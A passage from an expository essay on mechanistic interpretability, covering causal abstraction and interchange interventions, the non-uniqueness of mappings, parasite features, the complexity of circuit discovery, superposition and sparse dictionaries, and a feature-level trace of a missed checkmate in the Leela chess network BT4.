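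Researchers can tell the two apart by exchanging an intermediate result between problems. In ordinary column addition, for example, the units produce a carry to the tens. If a model uses this method, replacing the carry in 48 + 36 with the one from 27 + 15, which is the same, should leave the answer at 84. Replacing it with the carry from 21 + 14, which is zero, should change the answer to 74. Brinkmann and colleagues' exchange of nodes between trees was a test of the first kind, in which the answer should stay the same. If a model has no such intermediate result, these exchanges will not work consistently for any component.

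Researchers can also disable a component and see which problems the network then gets wrong. Disabling the carry should affect all sums that need it, whatever their size, while disabling a rule for results between 150 and 180 should mainly affect answers in that range. Researchers need to choose the problems carefully, because a step in a general procedure may also matter for only some of them. If they disable the last climbing head in the tree network, for instance, the network should still find short paths.

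A third test is to give the network larger problems. A general procedure should keep working on them until it runs out of something specific, such as layers or signal strength. The tree network's main procedure reaches its limit after five steps, and the Sokoban network's paths fade with distance. One change of scale let the Sokoban network plan much longer paths, so it probably does not rely on memorised solutions for boards of the training size.

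A network can pass these tests on some problems and fail them on others. On long paths, swapping the outputs of the tree network's last two heads made it give wrong answers with high confidence, because those heads were doing more than climbing the tree. Averaging the results over all path lengths could have hidden both the climbing procedure and the fallback used on long paths.

### Why these networks could be traced

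Both networks were small enough to inspect completely. Taufeeque and colleagues could look at all 96 channels of the Sokoban network by hand, and Brinkmann and colleagues had only six attention heads to explain. The Sokoban research grew out of a simpler case, described in *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, in which a network solves mazes by marking dead ends until only the route is left.

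The grid helped just as much. The Sokoban network's memory has a place for every square, although the researchers had to correct for channels that were shifted by a square or two. The network applies the same kernels at every square, so understanding what a kernel does at one square explains what it does on the whole board. Sokoban's rules are also local, since a push moves a box only to a neighbouring square. Language models receive arithmetic in a much less convenient form. Llama 3 8B represents each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so its input doesn't separate the digits that column addition needs. Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model that reads one digit at a time might use a different method.

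Finally, the researchers knew which procedures to look for. Working backwards from a goal and searching from both ends are textbook methods, and the researchers could use them as an engineer uses a library of adders and counters. Knowing the textbook method also helped Nikankin and colleagues, because they could compare the neurons with it. But a network might use a procedure that is in no textbook, and researchers could then mistake its parts for unrelated rules or leave them unlabelled.

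It is unclear how far the Sokoban results extend to other networks and tasks. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different type of network that plays Sokoban, and in a network of the original type that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

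## What makes one mapping from parts to concepts correct?

Interpreting a high number in the Sokoban network's "box right" channel as a planned push to the right relies on a mapping. Taufeeque and colleagues supported their mapping by changing such numbers and observing the effect on the plan. Philosophers worried about mappings long before such experiments were possible, because someone free to choose any mapping seems able to find any program in any object.

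### The program in the rock

Suppose a chess program passes through a thousand internal states while it chooses a move. A rock's atoms vibrate, so the rock also passes through a thousand physical states in that time. We could write a table that pairs the rock's first state with the program's first state, the second with the second, and so on. Under this table, the rock has gone through every step of the program and chosen the same move.

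If an object runs a program whenever some mapping matches its states to the program's states, then a rock or a wall runs every program, and both play chess just as Deep Blue does. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 made arguments of this kind famous, as Geiger, Harding and Icard recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025).

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a real implementation must also match what the program would have done in other states. If the opponent had moved a different knight, the chess program would have gone through different states and perhaps chosen a different move. The table covers only the states that actually occurred. Chalmers also required each part of the program's state to correspond to a separate part of the object, with the same causal relations between the parts. The 6502 meets both requirements when it counts material.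 If the number at address 240 had been 6 instead of 5, adding a knight would have made it 9 instead of 8.

### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues make these requirements precise with causal models. A causal model is a list of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. The steps of an algorithm and the neurons of a network can both be described this way. In the simplest case, a mapping assigns a separate group of neurons to each variable of the algorithm and specifies which activations correspond to each value.

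The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on the two have matching effects:

τ(Run(*L* after *i*)) = Run(*H* after ω(*i*))

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm and *i* is an intervention on the network. The function τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω does the same for interventions. Intervening on the network and then translating the outcome must give the same result as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm.

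Most experiments use interchange interventions, which set a variable to the value it would have had with a different input. In a neural network, this is called activation patching. The experimenter makes the same replacement in the algorithm to get an exact prediction of the network's output.

A network that computes XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs *a* and *b* is 1. One algorithm for this is "(*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*)". Suppose someone claims that a particular neuron holds "*a* and *b*". To test this, an experimenter runs the network on the input (0,1), where "*a* or *b*" is 1 and "*a* and *b*" is 0, so the output is 1. The experimenter then replaces the neuron's activation with the one it has for the input (1,1), where "*a* and *b*" is 1. In the algorithm, this replacement gives "1 and not 1", which is 0. If the claim is correct, the network's output must therefore change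 to 0.

Sometimes replacing the neuron's value should leave the output unchanged. With the input (0,0), "*a* or *b*" is 0, so the algorithm gives 0 whatever the neuron holds. Four inputs with replacements from four inputs make 16 combinations, and the algorithm's output changes in five of them. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of combinations in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. A neuron with no effect on the output would still score 11 out of 16, or 69 per cent, so a seemingly good score may be little evidence that the mapping is correct.

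### Many mappings pass

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) checked whether such a strict test leaves only one mapping, using networks small enough to try nearly every possibility. The first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly.

They first ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR without error. For each of these, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates that agreed with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per subnetwork, or 45,543 in total.

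They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and trying to place the steps of each in every possible set of neurons. They found 159 minimal mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. These included mappings for both algorithms, and at least one algorithm had them in several places.

When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on various logic gates and increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one reading.

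The larger counts are less worrying. A subnetwork that can compute XOR by itself is not necessarily the one the whole network relies on, and the search for readings compared activations without intervening on them. The 159 mappings passed a much harder test. Some of them may still differ harmlessly, because if one neuron just passes its value to another, an experimenter can find the same step in either, as an engineer can measure the same voltage at both ends of a wire. But two algorithms with different intermediate steps both got perfect scores, which is harder to dismiss.

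These tasks also have only four basic inputs, so there are few cases on which rival explanations could differ. When the researchers trained networks with three neurons per layer on more gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates, but not beyond. The problem persisted in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 subnetworks that reproduced those layers' output.

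### Re-encoding the activations

Méloux and colleagues assigned whole neurons to the steps of an algorithm, but trained networks often spread a concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore often re-encode a layer first, by applying a reversible function to its activations. They assign parts of the resulting list to the algorithm's variables, make the replacement there, apply the function in reverse, and run the rest of the network.

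A rotation is a simple re-encoding. For two neurons with activations *x* and *y*, one rotation gives the new numbers (*x* + *y*)/√2 and (*x* − *y*)/√2. If the network stores a concept in the sum of the two activations, the first new number now represents that concept by itself.

Geiger and colleagues describe a task in which a network sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. The natural algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match and then compares the two answers. Researchers could not find these steps in any set of neurons of a trained network, but they did find them after rotating its activations. Their method, distributed alignment search, trains the rotation to make the interchange interventions succeed.

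A more complicated re-encoding can reveal steps that the system does not seem to take. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit that computes the final answer directly from all four objects. Another component records whether the first pair matches, but the answer does not depend on it, and nothing records whether the second pair matches. Anyone who knows the final answer and the record for the first pair can still work out the second. If the answer is that the pairs are alike, and the first pair matches, then the second must match too. A re-encoding can therefore give "the second pair matches" its own variable, and the circuit then counts as running the step-by-step algorithm. But to change "the first pair matches" in this circuit, an experimenter has to replace the rule by which it computes the answer, not just change a stored value.

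In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) assume that each concept has its own block of numbers. They prove that a re-encoding is guaranteed to preserve every causal abstraction built on those blocks only if it transforms each block separately and reversibly, then at most rearranges the numbers.

They illustrate the alternative with two concepts. The old code stores each concept as a single bit, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the new code stores *y*₁ = *x*₁ XOR *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₂. In the old code, an experimenter sets the first concept to 0 by writing 0 into *x*₁. In the new code, the experimenter has to copy *y*₂ into *y*₁, so the value to write depends on the other concept. Reading the first concept also takes both bits. The circuit with the four objects mixes its concepts in much the same way.

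This theorem removes some apparent disagreements. Two training runs may encode the same concept with different numbers inside a block, but both encodings support the same conclusions as long as researchers replace whole blocks. Zaghw and colleagues transferred interventions between separately trained models in a small artificial experiment, and the interventions still had approximately the intended effects. But the theorem takes the blocks as given, so researchers still have to identify them in each network.

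### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the re-encoding can be any reversible function at all. They prove that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of sentences.
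- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has some setting of its activations that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that use values produced by actual inputs, as interchange interventions do. Sutter and colleagues argue that real networks usually nearly meet its conditions.

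The second and third conditions explain how such a mapping is possible. Every input leaves a unique pattern in each layer, so the re-encoding can identify the input from the pattern and compute the algorithm's value at that step. After the experimenter replaces this value, the reverse function can compute the algorithm's new output and produce activations that make the network give that output. In effect, the re-encoding itself runs the algorithm. The rock example has the same problem, but this mapping covers every input, so it also gets the other cases right.

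Sutter and colleagues also found such mappings in practice, using a simple language task. A sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person to whom Kristi gives something. The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate step, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The researchers looked for this step in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using a small reversible neural network as the re-encoding.

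They found it with 100 per cent accuracy in models of every size while the weights were still random. A random model cannot do the task, so the ability must have come from the re-encoding. The researchers measured this accuracy on sentences they had not used to train the re-encoding, but which contained the same names as the training sentences. Accuracy was low when they tested it on new names.

A flexible re-encoding can also remove evidence about where a step takes place. In a small network trained on the task with two pairs of objects, rotations found the step-by-step algorithm easily in the early layers but much less well in the third. This difference seemed to show where the steps took place. With the more flexible re-encoding, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, and exceeded 80 per cent even in the first layer of a network with random weights.

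Geiger and colleagues are somewhat reassured that the re-encodings the theorem shows to exist are hard to learn. In the experiment, they were hard to learn for only one of the algorithms, which copies the first object as an intermediate step and never got far above 50 per cent.

### Restricting the mapping to linear functions

The theorem no longer applies if the re-encoding must be linear. A linear function cannot identify an input and look up the answer, for the same reason that a linear probe on the raw board cannot detect bishops on opposite colours.

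Requiring the mapping to be linear also gives more believable results. The largest Pythia model began to learn the task with the two names after about 3,000 training steps. The linear mapping's accuracy rose roughly along with the model's ability, whereas the most flexible re-encoding was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear mappings, but that they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument. However, the linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model itself on the task, so it too may have learned part of the answer.

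A network need not store its concepts linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks encoded each symbol's identity as the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence as the vector's length, and no linear mapping can separate the two. Geiger and colleagues add that nobody had yet found such a case for an intermediate variable in a large pretrained language model. Researchers who search only for linear mappings are therefore assuming that the network they study stores its concepts linearly, and they will miss concepts that the network uses if they are wrong. Allowing nonlinear mappings, however, may lead them to find concepts that the network does not use.

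*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear mappings can find things that are not there. It begins with a thought experiment about a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the activation *s* determines the verb, with negative values producing "is" and positive values producing "are". Another activation, *g*, is −1 if the subject is a man and +1 if it is a woman, but no later part of the model uses it. For both "the man" and "the woman", *s* is −0.5, so the model writes "is".

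A rotation gives the new number *u* = (*g* + *s*)/√2, which is −1.5/√2 for the man and 0.5/√2 for the woman. An experimenter replaces the man's *u* with the woman's, leaves the other new number unchanged and rotates back. The increase of 2/√2 in *u* adds 1 to *g* and 1 to *s*, so *s* becomes +0.5 and the model writes "are". Gender has no effect on the verb in normal operation, but the intervention seems to show that the model uses the subject's gender to decide whether the verb is plural.

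Sutter and colleagues call *u* a parasite feature. It joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that an invertible linear mapping can join directions in this way whenever the inputs are separated clearly enough, and that a similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. In the language model Pythia 1B, they trained a mapping slightly more flexible than a rotation, and it made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural.

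The second example, swapping a carry between two sums, is more plausible than that result, which no researcher would have believed. If a model stores the carry as a variable, replacing the carry of 1 in 27 + 64 with the carry of 0 from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible mapping found one that worked well on sums outside the mapping's training set.

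The researchers then examined the two dimensions that the mapping used. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but the answer changed by ten along the perpendicular diagonal. By contrast, for a feature that the model does use, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, each group of inputs already lay in the region that produced its own output. Removing the two dimensions from the addition model lowered its accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this does not prove that the model never uses those dimensions. But the researchers also trained similar mappings that made the supposed carry shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which is hard to explain if it really is a carry.

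Exchanging a carry can evidently give a false positive if the experimenter trains the mapping to make the exchange succeed. This is less of a problem for the main experiments on Leela, because Jenner and colleagues intervened on the network directly, without a trained mapping that could have combined two unrelated directions.

### Is it enough to predict and control?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that explanations do not have to be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which refer to different quantities but make the same predictions. On this view, several mappings can be equally good if each lets people predict and control what the network does.

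Whether this is acceptable depends on what people want to do. The false carry is good enough for someone who only wants to lower Llama's answers by ten. It would mislead someone who wants to know why the model sometimes makes addition mistakes, because repairing a part the model doesn't use wouldn't fix them.

Geiger and colleagues accept much of the pragmatic view. They are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that people can find in it through some re-encoding, because each one gives them a way to control the network, at least in principle. But they deny that every implementation explains the network's behaviour. If people only wanted to account for a fixed list of inputs and outputs, a causal abstraction would give them nearly all they need. In practice, people see a small sample of what a system does and want to know what it will do with other inputs or after further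 training.

Their example is a child who can tell whether two pairs of shapes or faces are alike. If the child really checks each pair and compares the answers, the ability should extend to a pair of arrows that point up or down, as long as the child can tell up from down. If the child fails with arrows, the supposed variable "these two are the same" meant at most "these two shapes or faces are the same". A mapping built from a table of known cases can't predict how the child will do with arrows.

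This emphasis on new cases also explains why a slightly inaccurate algorithm can be the better description. Suppose a network follows the step-by-step procedure except for one pair of objects, which it wrongly treats as matching. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, but the network never makes a mistake by that algorithm's standard. With the simpler algorithm, people can say that the network's answer is wrong because it misrepresents one pair. Geiger and colleagues suggest that such simpler descriptions may also predict better.

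In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Huang, Tao and colleagues tested whether mappings help predict new behaviour. They used the language model Llama 3 8B Instruct and five kinds of task for which researchers had found at least part of the procedure. In one, the model has to say whether an item costs between two given amounts. They then changed something that should not matter, such as the currency or the spelling, and tried to predict which of the model's answers would be right.

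Their most successful method is to run the model on a new prompt, take the activations said to hold an intermediate variable, and insert them into runs on familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. If the outputs change as the algorithm predicts, the model has probably computed the variable properly for the new prompt, so they predict that it will answer that prompt correctly. They score these predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. When they translated the task with the two names into other languages, the method scored 0.997, while predictions based on the model's confidence scored at most 0.77.

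The method gave the best predictions for eight of ten such changes, and its average score was 13.84 per cent higher than that of earlier methods. It was less useful for multiple-choice questions on many subjects, where researchers know little about the procedure beyond the format of the question.

Some mappings in early layers had high interchange intervention accuracy but were poor at predicting which answers would be right. Huang and colleagues think the model computes the mapped variables whether or not it answers correctly. They propose using prediction to choose between mappings that do equally well under intervention. All the mappings in their study were linear, so it does not show whether prediction would also expose more flexible mappings. The re-encoding for random Pythia models failed on unfamiliar names, which suggests that prediction often would.

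### Conditions that narrow the choice

Requiring a mapping to be simple rules out the most extreme cases. The table for the rock needs a new entry for every moment, and someone has to run the chess program to fill it in. Unrestricted re-encodings have the same fault, because most of the computation takes place in the mapping. But researchers have no agreed way to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy justifies, and they never settled the same dispute about probes. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest subnetwork still left more than one explanation in their experiments, and they ask why anyone should reject a completely different explanation for having one more node. A simple mapping can also be wrong, as the false carry was, even though it needed only two dimensions and a linear mapping.

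Some researchers get a single answer by assuming more about the system. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn the algorithm's variables from the low-level parts, without proposing an algorithm first. They assume that the parts affect one another only through a small number of hidden factors. They also assume that each factor has some parts that influence only that factor and some that only that factor influences. Under these assumptions, they prove that the factors are unique apart from changes such as renaming them. The proof doesn't show whether a particular network meets the assumptions.

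Independent evidence does more to exclude mappings like the false carry than further interchange interventions do. The experimenters had trained that mapping to pass such interventions, so passing more of them, even on new sums, added little support for it. The position of ordinary inputs and the small effect of removing the two dimensions counted against the mapping, because neither had been used in the training. The connections between parts can also provide independent evidence, as the kernels did in the Sokoban network.

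Predictions are most useful when the new cases differ in kind from those used to find the mapping. The false carry worked on new sums. The re-encoding for random Pythia models worked on new sentences but failed on new names. The account of the Sokoban network passed such a test on boards far larger than any in training. If two mappings give the same predictions for every new case, prediction cannot separate them, but the choice between them may then matter as little as the choice between Lagrange's equations and Hamilton's.

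By these standards, the mapping for material in the 6502 is about as secure as a mapping can be. Material is represented as an ordinary binary number, the source code independently confirms this, and the mapping works for any position on the board. The mapping for the Sokoban channels is the next most secure. Several methods give consistent evidence of look-ahead in Leela, but that evidence is a weaker guide to what the network will do, because Leela can look ahead to a winning line and still play another move.

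## Why does reading the parts fail in large networks, and what is used instead?

Taufeeque and colleagues could examine all 96 channels of the Sokoban network by hand, but the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied has 109 million parameters, and the weights of the most advanced language models take up terabytes. Size is only part of the problem. A memory chip can have billions of transistors and still be easy to understand, because it is mostly copies of the same small circuit. Large trained networks are harder to understand because they also contain parts that can substitute for one another, neurons that respond to unrelated things, and functions spread over many layers.

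### Backup parts and combinations

Suppose two attention heads both copy the information that a rook can reach h4, and the network needs only one copy. Removing either head alone doesn't change the network's move, so someone who removes one head at a time would conclude that neither matters. They would have to remove both to see what the heads do.

Networks can also make up for the loss of a part when they contain no exact duplicate of it. Removing the part changes the inputs to later parts, whose outputs may shift in a way that partly replaces the missing contribution. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind, lists self-repair among the obstacles to reverse-engineering a whole network, because it prevents researchers from getting clean information from their interventions.

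To find backups, an experimenter has to remove parts in combination. The 6502's 3,510 switching transistors form about 6.2 million pairs and about 7.2 billion groups of three. Someone who does not know how many parts to remove together has to consider every subset. Each of the 360 heads in Jenner and colleagues' network can be kept or removed, which gives 2³⁶⁰ subsets, or about 10¹⁰⁸. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need more than 10⁹¹ years.

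### Which searches are feasible?

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) identifies the questions for which a cleverer method than trying every subset could exist. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied networks made only of layers of artificial neurons. Every transformer also contains such layers.

One of their problems is to find a subnetwork, with at most a given number of neurons, that produces the same output as the whole network for one particular input. This problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed subnetwork quickly by running it, but a method that always found one quickly would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Finding a small subnetwork that matches the whole network on every possible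 input belongs to a class they believe is harder still, because even checking a proposal means ruling out exceptions among all the inputs.

Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output is also intractable, as is finding a small set of activations to patch so that the network produces the output it would give for a different input. Both problems remain intractable in networks with few layers. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that no fast method can guarantee a set close to the smallest possible one, under several definitions of "close".

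Other questions can be answered quickly. A program can find all the neurons that respond strongly to every example of a concept and weakly to every counterexample, since it only has to record their activations. Marr's imaginary grandmother cell would therefore be easy to find if it existed. A program can also find backups quickly if the researcher has a short list of candidates. Ten heads have only 1,024 subsets, so the program can test them all.

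Adolfi and colleagues also describe a compromise they call a quasi-minimal subnetwork. It performs the task and contains at least one neuron that it is known to need, though it may also contain many that it does not. To find one, a program can list the neurons in any order and remove them one by one until the output changes. The neurons that remained just before the change still perform the task, and that set needs the last neuron removed. The program can search faster by repeatedly halving the part of the list in which a change must occur, so a million neurons require only about 20 tests.

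A popular automatic method removes components one at a time, whenever doing so barely changes the output. Adolfi and colleagues think it mostly solves this easier problem, which would explain why its subnetworks often contain unnecessary parts and fail on new inputs. Removing parts one at a time can also miss a smaller solution. If one neuron adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing either one changes the output, so the method keeps both, even though removing them together would leave the score unchanged.

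These proofs concern the worst case. Checking whether two chips compute the same function is also hard in the worst case, but solvers can do it for many real adders. Trained networks might also have a structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the experiments so far are evidence against this. They suggest translating some of the single-input problems into the logical form these solvers accept.

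*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) avoids testing subsets by estimating the connections between components statistically from their activations. The computation required grows with the number of pairs of locations, which is far smaller than the number of subsets. But someone still has to confirm the connections by intervening, because statistical estimates can include false links, like those Jonas and Kording found between parts of the 6502.

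### More features than neurons

Finding the right neurons may not help if each one helps represent several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation for this overlap is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron.

Two numbers are enough to store three features. Suppose the network represents them by

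A = (1, 0), B = (−1/2, √3/2), C = (−1/2, −√3/2)

These are three arrows 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, a later neuron multiplies the two numbers by the feature's own two numbers and adds the products. If only A is active, this gives 1 for A and −1/2 for both B and C. A function that replaces negative values with zero then removes the two false readings. If A and B are both active, the result for each is only 1/2. If all three are active, they cancel out, so the layer stores (0, 0).

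The arrangement therefore works only if the features are rarely active together. It also makes the individual numbers hard to interpret. The first number goes up with A and down with B and C, so it doesn't correspond to a single concept.

Larger layers have room for far more features. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, two random directions typically have an overlap, or cosine, of about 1/32, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A network can therefore store many more than 1,024 features there with little interference between any two. It can also spread one function over several layers, a form of superposition that Nanda and colleagues consider a particular obstacle.

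### Sparse dictionaries and replacement layers

If only a few features are active at a time, researchers can try to recover them by looking for directions that make every activation the sum of just a few terms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as learning a dictionary:

*a* ≈ *Dz*

Here *a* is a list of activations, each column of *D* is the direction of one feature, and *z* lists how active each feature is. The dictionary usually has many more features than *a* has numbers, but nearly all the numbers in *z* are zero. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Jiao and colleagues used on Maia-2, learns both the dictionary and a way to calculate *z* from *a*. Its training penalises errors in the reconstructed activations and limits how many features are active.

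This method cannot separate features that always occur together. If the positions in the training data that have a passed pawn are exactly the ones that have an open file, one feature for the combination reconstructs the activations as well as two.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network but not how the network computed them. For this, researchers train replacement layers, which imitate the calculation of a particular part. A transcoder takes the input *x* of a set of neurons and predicts their output *y*:

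*z* = Top-*K*(*W*<sub>E</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>E</sub>)

*ŷ* = *W*<sub>D</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>D</sub>

The encoder table *W*<sub>E</sub> and the constants *b*<sub>E</sub> give each feature a score. Top-*K* keeps the *K* highest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder table *W*<sub>D</sub> has one column for each feature, and the prediction *ŷ* is the sum of the active features' columns, each multiplied by its score, plus a constant. For example, if *K* is 2 and four features score 0.2, 3, 0.1 and 1.5, the prediction is 3 times the second column plus 1.5 times the fourth, plus the constant.

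Attention heads need a different replacement because they copy information between squares or words. A low-rank sparse attention module, or Lorsa, contains thousands of very small heads, each of which carries a single number per square. The activation of one of these features on square *i* is

*z*<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *A*<sub>*ij*</sub> (*w*<sub>V</sub> · *x*<sub>*j*</sub>)

where *x*<sub>*j*</sub> is the network's list for square *j*, *w*<sub>V</sub> reduces the list to one number, and *A*<sub>*ij*</sub> determines how much square *i* copies from square *j*. The module then adds the feature's own direction, multiplied by *z*<sub>*i*</sub>, to its output for square *i*. Each term in the sum belongs to one square, so a researcher can see, for instance, that an activation on h7 comes from a bishop on d3.

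### Leela in half a million features

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of replacement for every layer of BT4, a larger Leela policy network than the one Jenner and colleagues studied. BT4 has 15 layers with 32 attention heads each, and represents each square with a list of 1,024 numbers. Without search, it solves 99.6 per cent of puzzles with a checkmate in one move and 70.7 per cent of those with a checkmate in five.

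Each transcoder and each attention module has 16,384 features, 30 of which are active on a given square. The whole network has 491,520 features. Lin and colleagues trained the replacements on 800 million squares, or 12.5 million positions, from games on Lichess.

Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored how consistent each feature's activations seemed, from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.15 for transcoder features, 3.73 for attention features and 2.05 for the network's own neurons. The attention features would have been easier to interpret if the players had seen which squares those features copied from. The players also judged the learned features to be more complex than the neurons, so a preference for trivial patterns does not fully explain the higher scores. With only three raters, the large gap matters more than the exact averages.

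Lin and colleagues also wrote rules to test their interpretations of some features. Precision is the share of squares where the feature is active that also fit the rule, and recall is the share of squares fitting the rule where the feature is active.

| Proposed meaning of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight stands here | 100% | 100% |
| The network's preferred move ends here | 99.2% | 78.7% |
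| This square has the same colour as the king's | 100% | 8.6% |
| The enemy queen threatens checkmate here | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| The network's preferred move starts here | 88.0% | 1.7% |

The knight feature is as good as a labelled wire in a chip, but the feature for the start of a move is active on only about 17 of every 1,000 squares from which the preferred move starts. Lin and colleagues suspect feature splitting, in which a dictionary contains several narrow features instead of one broad one. The feature might respond only to rook moves along the back rank, for instance. If so, "the preferred move starts here" is true in nearly every case where the feature is active, but it is too broad a description, and a narrower rule should have much higher recall. Nobody has found that rule yet, so it is not known what the feature represents.

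The published table covers 21 of the 491,520 features. At one minute each, a person would need about four years of full-time work to interpret them all. Lin and colleagues report that language models still cannot do this reliably.

### A missed checkmate

In one position, White can checkmate at once by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. A bishop on d3 protects the queen, and Black's own knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from recapturing. A hand-written engine would find this move with the shallowest search. BT4 gave it a probability of 28.8 per cent, behind a pawn capture on g7 (35.8 per cent) and just ahead of a queen capture on d7 (26.1 per cent).

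To trace these choices, Lin and colleagues subtracted the contribution of each active feature in turn and measured the change in a move's probability. They kept the 200 features with the largest effects and connected two features if removing the earlier one changed the later one by more than a tenth.

Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop from square d3 to square h7. Blocking all three transfers lowered the probability of the checkmate only from 28.75 to 23.35 per cent. BT4 seems to repeat this information at several depths, because bishop features at these three depths add nearly the same direction to the network's lists, with cosines of 0.82 to 0.97, compared with 0.17 for random pairs. When the researchers subtracted the features' contribution twice, the probability fell to 0.7 per cent. But subtracting twice leaves a negative amount of each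 feature instead of just removing it, so the smaller drop better measures how much the move depends on these features.

Another feature is active on squares that an enemy rook defends along its rank. It was active on g7 but not on h7. Copying its activation to h7 lowered the probability of the checkmate to 9.32 per cent, as expected if the network uses the feature to determine whether the rook could recapture.

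White's pawn on g2 plays no part in the checkmate, but taking it off the board raised the probability of the right move to 91.7 per cent. Removing the first-layer feature for "own pawn" on g2 raised it to 90.6 per cent. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 gives too much weight to defence. With the pawn in place, later features represent White's queen as protected and place the danger of a rook check on g2 instead of g7. The researchers think this favours cautious moves.

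This explanation is less secure than the ones for the bishop and the rook. Removing the pawn feature in the first layer is almost the same experiment as removing the pawn, so it reveals little about what happens in between. Changing the steps in between had much smaller effects. Suppressing the feature for queen exchanges raised the probability of the checkmate by 3.62 per cent, and copying the rook threat to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture from 35.78 to 32.58 per cent. Most of the jump from 28.8 to over 90 per cent remains unexplained.

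Lin and colleagues also examined the knight sacrifice on g6 that Jenner and colleagues had used. Features for a rook attack were active on h4, where the rook would later give checkmate, and a feature in the last layer carried this information back to g6. This result, from a different method and network, supports the earlier evidence of look-ahead.

For many other positions, they compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two favourite moves. On average, the two lists shared about 13 features, or 7.05 per cent of all the distinct features on them. When the network strongly preferred one move, removing a feature had a large effect on later features for the same move and very little on those for the other. BT4 therefore seems to work out the scores of candidate moves largely separately. This fits Cruz's finding of two lines in one forward pass, but it is not evidence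 that the network compares the lines before the output.

### What the replacement leaves out

In every layer, the replacements account for more than 60 per cent of the variance in the output they imitate, so as much as 40 per cent may be missing in the worst layers. Lin and colleagues made their changes inside the original network, where the missing part still influences the move, so the effects they measured are real. But some of the pathways that produce those effects may not appear in the diagram. A stricter test would swap in all 30 replacements at once and have the resulting network play chess, since small errors in early layers could add up.

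The account of each position is also short only because Lin and colleagues discard most of the active features. A single position has 57,600 active features (30 on each of 64 squares in each of 30 modules), and the researchers kept 200, about a third of one per cent. Their diagram explains one move in one position. To describe a general procedure, somebody would have to find out what many such diagrams have in common.

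Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that this conflict between detail and brevity is unavoidable. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep in mind perhaps a paragraph, or about a kilobyte. An explanation that short would have to compress the model by a factor of a billion. If this were possible, they argue, a much simpler model could probably have done the same job. A summary would also leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

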